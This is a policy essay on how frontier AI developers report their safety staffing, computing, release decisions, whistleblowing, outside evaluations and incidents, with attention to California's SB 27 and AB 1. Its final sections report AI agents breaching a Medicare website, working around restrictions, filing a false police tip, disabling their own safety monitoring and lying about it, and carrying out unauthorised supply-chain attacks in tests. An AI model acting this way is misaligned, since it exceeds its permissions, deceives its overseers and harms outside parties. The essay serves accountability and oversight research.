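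A California bill would go further on computing power, though not on staff. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing resources between safety research and advancing their models. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill, writes in *RTFB* that its provisions include "minimums to spend on safety and security".

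The minimum concerns computing power, so a company could meet it without hiring anyone. The bill doesn't set the amount, but it would let California's Office of Emergency Services set one from July 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The Office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). The reporting requirement would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, and the reports would also include surveys of employees, for example about how much AI speeds up their work.

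Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, which makes their criticisms more telling. They note that independent verification would begin only in October 2028 and that the regulator could not audit the figures before then. They also think companies could manipulate the measure, a count of computing operations, because each developer could choose how to count them and which chips to use for which work.

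For example, a company might spend equal amounts on old and new chips, with the new chips performing three times as many operations per dollar. If it ran all its safety work on the new chips and everything else on the old ones, safety would account for 75% of its operations but only half its spending. If it did the reverse, safety would account for 25% of its operations. Requiring companies to report both operations and cost would make this trick easier to spot.

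The bill's prospects are uncertain. The legislature has yet to consider it, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would override, for three years, state laws on AI model development. That draft has not been formally introduced.

### Objections to publishing the numbers

Companies could inflate a count of safety staff by relabelling people. If the invented company moved 50 engineers who reduce ordinary factual errors into its safeguards team, its safety share would rise from 15% to 20% of technical staff without anyone's work changing. Listed companies address a similar problem in their accounts by restating the previous year's figures whenever they change a definition. An AI developer could do the same, so that readers could see that the increase came from relabelling.

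An outside auditor could compare the published figures with payroll records and a sample of job descriptions. This would be simpler than judging whether a biology test was good enough. Companies would also have less incentive to cheat if the law required them to disclose the numbers but set no minimum. A minimum would reward companies for hiring people with "safety" in their job titles, even if those people had nothing useful to do.

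A more serious difficulty is that people outside safety teams also do safety work. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model reduces severe risk, and so does a researcher who finds a training method that makes models more honest as well as more useful. A company that spreads this work widely might have a smaller safety headcount than one that gives it to an isolated department, yet be safer. This is a good reason for caution when comparing companies with different structures, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. The separate row for part-time contributions would capture some of this work, and readers can still compare a company's figures with its own from the year before.

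Publishing staff totals by function would probably do little to help rivals poach staff, which is another concern developers might have. The totals don't include names, and rivals can already find many safety researchers through their papers and LinkedIn profiles. OpenAI named two of its safety leaders in a public survey while withholding the size of their teams. Figures for very small teams could reveal who had left, so a company could report them as "fewer than five". It could also publish departure figures several months late, which would make them less useful to recruiters without hiding trends.

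The newest objection is that headcounts matter less as AI agents do more of the research. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects, and METR estimates that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If safety research sped up by the same amount, 60 alignment researchers could do what about 114 did before, and a company might reasonably let its safety team shrink.

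However, the researchers who make models more capable have the same agents, so a safety team that shrank while theirs stayed the same size would fall further behind. How much computing power each group gets largely determines what the agents work on. The split in computing power should therefore become more informative as research becomes more automated. SB 27 would count running AI agents for frontier research as part of a developer's research computing.

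Staff numbers would still matter because a company needs people who understand the results of agents' experiments well enough to notice when an agent has made a mistake or misreported what it did. If a company's agents produced ten times as many safety experiments as a year earlier and the same 60 people had to check them, each person would have a tenth of the time for each experiment. A developer that relies heavily on agents should disclose how many people review the agents' safety work, as well as how much computing power the agents get.

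## What reports say about who decides and who can object

A company can release a model that its safety staff consider too dangerous, because someone else usually makes the decision. To hold the company to account, readers need to know who decided, what advice that person received and whether anyone could have stopped them.

The EU Code of Practice has the fullest list of roles. Measure 8.1 asks a company to assign responsibility for owning a risk, for supporting and monitoring its management, for overseeing the process, and for assuring the board that the process works, according to the Future of Life Institute, which used the Code as a benchmark in its Summer 2026 index. A board committee or an independent body oversees the process, and the head of internal audit, for example, might assure the board that it works. This stops the people who want to launch a model from being the only ones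 to judge its safety. But companies describe these arrangements to the AI Office, so a company could assign every role without disclosing any of them to the public.

The table shows what five companies disclose in their own frameworks. For Anthropic and xAI, it uses the versions the institute examined in June, which both companies have since revised.

| Company and framework | Who advises | Who decides | Role of the board |
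|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | Staff, through internal feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives decisions; must approve some of them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Not named | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified |
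| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer | General oversight of compliance |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not specified |

### A release decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from several parts of the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest others.

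The group can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, so it has no power to "filibuster". They also appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so someone who often recommended against releases could be off the group within a year.

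OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made the committee independent, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and promised that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's framework doesn't explicitly require those leaders to tell the committee when they reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

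OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, with redactions where necessary. It keeps an internal record of the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders may never learn whether the company's leaders followed it.

OpenAI used this procedure for its Astra model in August. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments had "led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained in that disclosure what it had paused and why,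 but used "we" throughout and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board. Readers therefore can't tell whether the group asked for the pause or whether anyone opposed it.

The same disclosure does describe a clear duty for some staff to stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule applies to training and internal testing and does not give these teams a say over releases.

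OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. When it disclosed the pause, it still planned to make that update but had not done so. It released Astra 16 days later, presumably under the 2025 rules on who decides.

Accounts differ on who assesses the risks at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. If each system card named the team responsible for each assessment, outsiders could at least see whether the work had moved to a different team.

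OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for California's law and the EU Code, adds little. It makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but the framework doesn't specify whether the board could keep a model off the European market. The document refers readers to the voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

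### The other four companies

Anthropic names two people who are accountable for decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, runs the policy and approves development and deployment decisions. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. After approving a Risk Report, they send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority.

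The Future of Life Institute could not tell whether the board or the Trust may veto such a decision. Both must approve it in one case, when a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. However, the chief executive and the officer may themselves judge whether the argument played a major role. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. The internal feedback on that conclusion would be very informative, but under the policy it goes to the board and the Trust, not to the public.

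Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third generation of Google DeepMind's framework as "our most comprehensive approach yet". That may be true of the risks it covers, but the framework has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 gave examples of the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that would approve the company's response to a dangerous model, including its AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 requires the "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release, but does not identify which role or committee decides. Google may well have a clear internal procedure, but outsiders would not know whom to question if a release went badly wrong.

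Meta's framework assigns risk assessments to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer. One passage requires the Chief AI Officer to approve each deployment, but another suggests that the Director could also approve a model. Either way, the person in charge of assessing the risk reports to the person who decides whether to accept it. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no stated power over a release.

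xAI's 2025 framework tied deployment to benchmark results but did not specify who would make the decision. It also allowed for the possibility that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Someone has to do that weighing, and the framework didn't identify them. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the document also predates the company's current ownership.

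### How outside reviewers rate these arrangements

METR found an accountability element in all twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. METR's definition of that element covers intentions to set up internal or external oversight, so a company could meet it without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of their study of the same twelve companies, and gave much lower marks. The median score for risk governance was 20%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest of the study's four areas. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, companies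 have less excuse for weak governance than for weak risk estimates.

Most of the twelve companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

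The Future of Life Institute gave companies two relevant grades in July. Its "Governance and Accountability" grade is based on each company's legal structure and three indicators about whistleblowing. Its "Safety Frameworks" grade takes into account how each company decides on releases.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
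| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Legal structure helps explain Anthropic's lead in the second column. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose as well as a duty to make money. OpenAI's operating company is one too, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation controls it. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies. xAI quietly gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

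The institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish a clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. More debatably, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This alone might achieve little, because the leaders would still choose the group's members and could appoint more agreeable ones. A committee veto could also make it harder to hold any one person responsible for a bad decision. It would probably be better to let the chief executive keep the final decision but require a board review and a public notice whenever they reject the group's advice. Members would then need some protection from removal, or the leaders could avoid these notices by replacing them with more agreeable people.

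### Telling a government about a dangerous model

A company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold is the level at which its own rules bar it from deploying a model. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether a formal written policy requires them to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds this threshold, even if they will not release it. The table shows the responses of the five companies that returned the survey, which xAI did not:

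| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No policy |
| Anthropic | No answer shown |
| Google DeepMind | "Other": aims to share relevant information with governments in some circumstances |
| Meta | No answer shown |
| Z.ai | Policy requires prompt notice to a regulator |

Z.ai gave the strongest answer, but it had not published a safety framework, so outsiders can't tell which threshold would trigger the notice. Google referred to its framework, which applies when a model at a critical level poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, Google only "aims" to share information, and only if sharing it would help make frontier AI safe. Google decides whether each condition is met.

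OpenAI has sometimes done more than its answer suggests. It told the public within a day of concluding that Astra might be rated Critical, although no written policy required it to tell a government. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of internal risk, which partly make up for the missing policy, but a summary can arrive three months after the company discovers a risk, by which time it may have used the model widely. The institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

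### Who can object from inside

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a warning. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code calls for a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and report problems without retaliation. One example it gives is publishing the whistleblower policy and reminding workers of it every year.

Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation, and the company described its internal policy in the survey. Meta's code mentions an unpublished whistleblower policy. xAI has no public policy but has said that employees may raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

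The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, giving zero wherever it had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Companies with similar averages differed in important ways. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days but none for letting anonymous reporters communicate with investigators, while Anthropic's scores on these two criteria were the reverse. No company got any points for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its system works. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so AI developers could presumably do the same.

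Who receives a complaint also matters. Under Anthropic's policy, at least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Meta is developing a procedure that will send reports of framework breaches to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous release would therefore go to that officer, among others.

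A written policy also can't guarantee that a company will treat critics well. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Anthropic has publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements and promises in its policy that none will stop people from raising safety concerns.

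SB 53 turns some of these protections into legal rights. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the authorities that the developer has violated the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has adopted the same protections.

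The law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out many people who might notice a danger, such as an engineer who trains models or a salesperson who learns that a customer has access without the usual safeguards. The contractors involved in Anthropic's 133 million exchanges without bioweapon filters would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

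California's general whistleblower law narrows the gap in protection for employees outside the safety teams, because it covers any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of the law. It should protect a salesperson who reports that a large developer has broken its own framework, which SB 53 makes illegal. These employees still lack protection if they report a danger that involves no suspected violation.

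That matters for release decisions because overruling safety advisers can be legal. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so an employee who revealed such a rejection would not be reporting a breach. To be protected, a covered employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a specific and substantial danger, while anyone else at the company would have little protection.

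### The minimum a reader needs

For each major release, a company should name the person who made the decision, record any dissent among its advisers, and state who had the power to stop the release. It should also disclose whether anyone used that power or overruled the advisers. This would take only a few sentences in a system card. For example:

> The advisory group recommended release. Two members objected that the tests of the cyber safeguards were too short. The chief executive approved the release on 1 September, and the board's safety committee reviewed the decision without changing it.

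OpenAI and Anthropic already have most of this information. OpenAI records its advisers' reasoning, and Anthropic gathers internal feedback for its board and the Trust. Google would first have to identify its "governance function", and Meta would have to clarify what its board can do.

Companies might reasonably worry that advisers will be less candid if the public can read their dissents. To reduce this risk, they could publish the number and subject of the objections without naming the people who made them. They could also leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Other institutions operate much more openly. The US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers vote in public, so when the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 against their advice, the disagreement was visible to everyone, and Congress investigated.

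Some companies would probably write "no adviser objected" in every system card. Even that would be useful, because if an adviser had objected, the company could be breaking SB 53's ban on false statements about how it implements its framework. An employee who told the authorities would then be reporting a violation rather than an unpopular but legal decision.

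## How outsiders can check the reports

Whistleblowers can expose a false report, but outsiders can't count on one coming forward. They have three other ways to check what a company publishes. Independent evaluators can test the model, regulators and auditors can demand unpublished documents, and real incidents can show how the model behaves outside tests.

### What external evaluators can see and publish

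OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey that they had commissioned outside tests before releasing their latest models. Z.ai had not commissioned any. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with several private groups. Anthropic named only the UK institute, whose tests covered cyberattacks, and referred readers to its system cards for the rest.

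The companies set the terms of these tests. Anthropic answered few of the questions about them, but the other three gave more detail:

| Term | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | A version without training to refuse harmful requests | The model with relevant safety filters off | A version without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Limits on use | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |
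| Payment | Free use of its models; no financial ties to three evaluators | Pays evaluators, whatever they conclude | No answer shown |
| Publication of findings | By evaluators, with OpenAI's approval, or by OpenAI | By Google, as a summary | No answer shown |

Removing safeguards lets evaluators see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. But no company reported letting evaluators retrain the model or directly examine its internal workings, the two deepest kinds of access in the survey. Such access would be most useful with a model that hides its abilities, because an evaluator could train it to use them or look inside it for signs that it had recognised a test.

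Outside testers also get little time with the models: the longest continuous access any company reported was between two and three weeks. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but didn't test it directly, partly because METR lacked the capacity. It is working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

OpenAI listed CAISI, the UK institute and METR as having no financial ties to it. It left Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio off that list, which suggests it pays them, but wrote that they have no role in its governance. Google checks its evaluators' independence and says payment never depends on their conclusions. Skilled testers need an income, so payment isn't a reason to dismiss a result. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract may soften its criticism without being asked.

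Control over publication probably matters more. Evaluators can publish freely about an OpenAI model if they test the public version on their own, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own cards contain. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for factual errors, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most worrying result.

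Readers are better protected when the evaluator also publishes its own account. METR has done this after a review by OpenAI, and said that the review did not change its conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down by difficulty results that OpenAI's card also reports. On tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both accounts report that neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Irregular's breakdown also shows that the difficulty labels are only rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

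Two other survey answers show limits on what outside tests can establish. OpenAI's external tests finished after broad internal deployment, too late to warn of problems with the model's early use inside the company. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess those risks before such deployment. Google made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and did not mention them in the model card. The changes may have been harmless, but SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much two versions of a model can differ.

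### A government test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In December, the UK AI Security Institute published results that support OpenAI's decision to rate its Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute developed in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

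GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to the AI Security Institute, in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the earlier, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

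The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

OpenAI doesn't claim that in its rating either. The test is good evidence that the models can attack a hardened target when given only a broad goal, which is one of the two ways to reach Critical under OpenAI's definition. But a single simulated network can't show how the models would perform against real targets with people defending them.

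The public also got this evidence late, because customers were already using both models when the institute published its results.

Outside tests are even more useful when they can challenge a reassuring claim. In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra appeared to misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The two findings could both be right, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse when it has an opportunity to attack.

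### Trust but verify

External evaluators depend on companies for access, but regulators can sometimes compel it. A state working group first outlined California's approach, known as "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group wanted developers to disclose more to the public and considered third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

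SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it doesn't require developers to undergo third-party checks. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and argue that California must strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might cause very rapid progress.

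The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than any of the three states' regulators, because it can test models itself and restrict their sale. But enforcement is still new, and no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public yet. The most visible enforcement effort so far is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

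The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices without a special AI law. If a company misled customers about a safeguard in a system card, the agency could in principle treat that as deception. Unlike most readers of these reports, it can insist on answers and impose consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the public may never see most of what the companies hand over.

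Other federal agencies have relied on voluntary guidance. In October, agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency urged developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would add much more verification to SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes its main provisions:

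- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

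In an emergency, the state could also stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

The bill would cover more companies than SB 53. It would define a large developer as any company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. According to Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, it would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

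Embedded evaluators could check things that a later audit can't. If a company weakened a safeguard for two weeks and then restored it, an evaluator might notice at the time, while an annual auditor would depend on the company's records. The state's role in assigning evaluators is another advantage over the Illinois system, where developers hire their own auditors.

One objection is cost. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no estimate yet of what companies would have to pay. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each per year would cost $5 million, which is 5% of the research budget of a company just above the threshold but 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion. The smallest companies covered would therefore be affected most, though California could reduce their costs by sending them fewer evaluators. For the largest companies, delays might cost more than the salaries. Another objection is security, because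 every additional person with access to a model's secrets is someone a spy could target.

Some critics also argue that strict rules protect the leading companies from competition, which is one form of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz expects this objection and replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies. His reply is good for start-ups far from the frontier, but weaker for a new company about to cross the spending threshold.

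Capture can also mean that inspectors grow too close to the people they inspect. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at the same nuclear plant. California could set a similar limit for evaluators and also require a waiting period before they join a developer.

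The small number of experts makes outside checks harder. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group is now at OpenAI. None of this suggests that they did anything wrong. A regulator needs people who understand the companies, and a state that excluded everyone with such connections might have few qualified people left.

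California has begun to address the shortage of auditors. In August, its legislature approved SB 813, which would set up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the state's new audit laws provide for certifying auditors but don't require a fully working registry until 1 January 2029. Illinois requires its first audits a year earlier. If AB 1 passed soon, California would compete with Illinois and the companies for many of the same people.

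AB 1 looks more likely to pass than most bills. Mowshowitz writes that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that the state's Department of Justice and Attorney General are formal co-sponsors. But the draft federal law that threatens SB 27 could also conflict with AB 1. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a Trump administration policy of removing AI regulation it considers burdensome.

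### What incidents revealed later

Outsiders can use a real incident to test a safety claim without an evaluator, but they first have to learn that the incident happened. In the most serious case with a well-documented timeline, the victim learned of the incident from the developer.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have and retrieved public and non-public data.

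OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

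The email explained how the model got in and what it read. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered to brief the agency. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the public heard about the breach in late September, when the government also disclosed that it might have affected three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

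OpenAI found the breach during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident in July. Its September system card for GPT-6 Astra cited that incident as a reason for tightening its controls. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* reported that, by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Most of these cases had therefore happened before OpenAI published the card, although it may not have discovered or finished investigating all of them by then. A system card covers one model, so it is poorly suited to reporting what earlier or unreleased models did. Periodic risk reports like Anthropic's are better for this, and OpenAI could publish something similar.

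Incidents during cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". On 9 October, it published a fuller account of its models' conduct, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

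In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Readers can't tell from a one-word change in a risk rating that such an incident can happen.

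Outside testing can lead to incidents. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet in unintended ways during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. The institute also published its own incident report and later described changes to its security, so readers can compare its account with OpenAI's.

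None of these cases clearly met California's threshold for a mandatory report:

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare website | June | Services Australia, 10 September; public, late September | Probably not |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July | Police, about two months later; public, October | Probably not |
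| OpenAI models go online during outside tests | By August | Public, August | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | Shortly before 20 October | Public, 20 October | Possibly |

Most critical safety incidents under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there is no sign of these here. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may not count as a frontier model under the law.

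The monitoring cases are closer to the threshold for reporting. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. If the company judged the added risk immaterial, it would not have to report the cases, and outsiders would have little basis for disputing that judgement.

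Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold. It points out that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing incidents, since a company that published nothing would look safer.

AB 1 would extend mandatory reporting to the loss-of-control incidents of last summer. If the Medicare breach had qualified and the reporting period had started by 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to officials in California, so Australia might still not have learned of the breach until that email.
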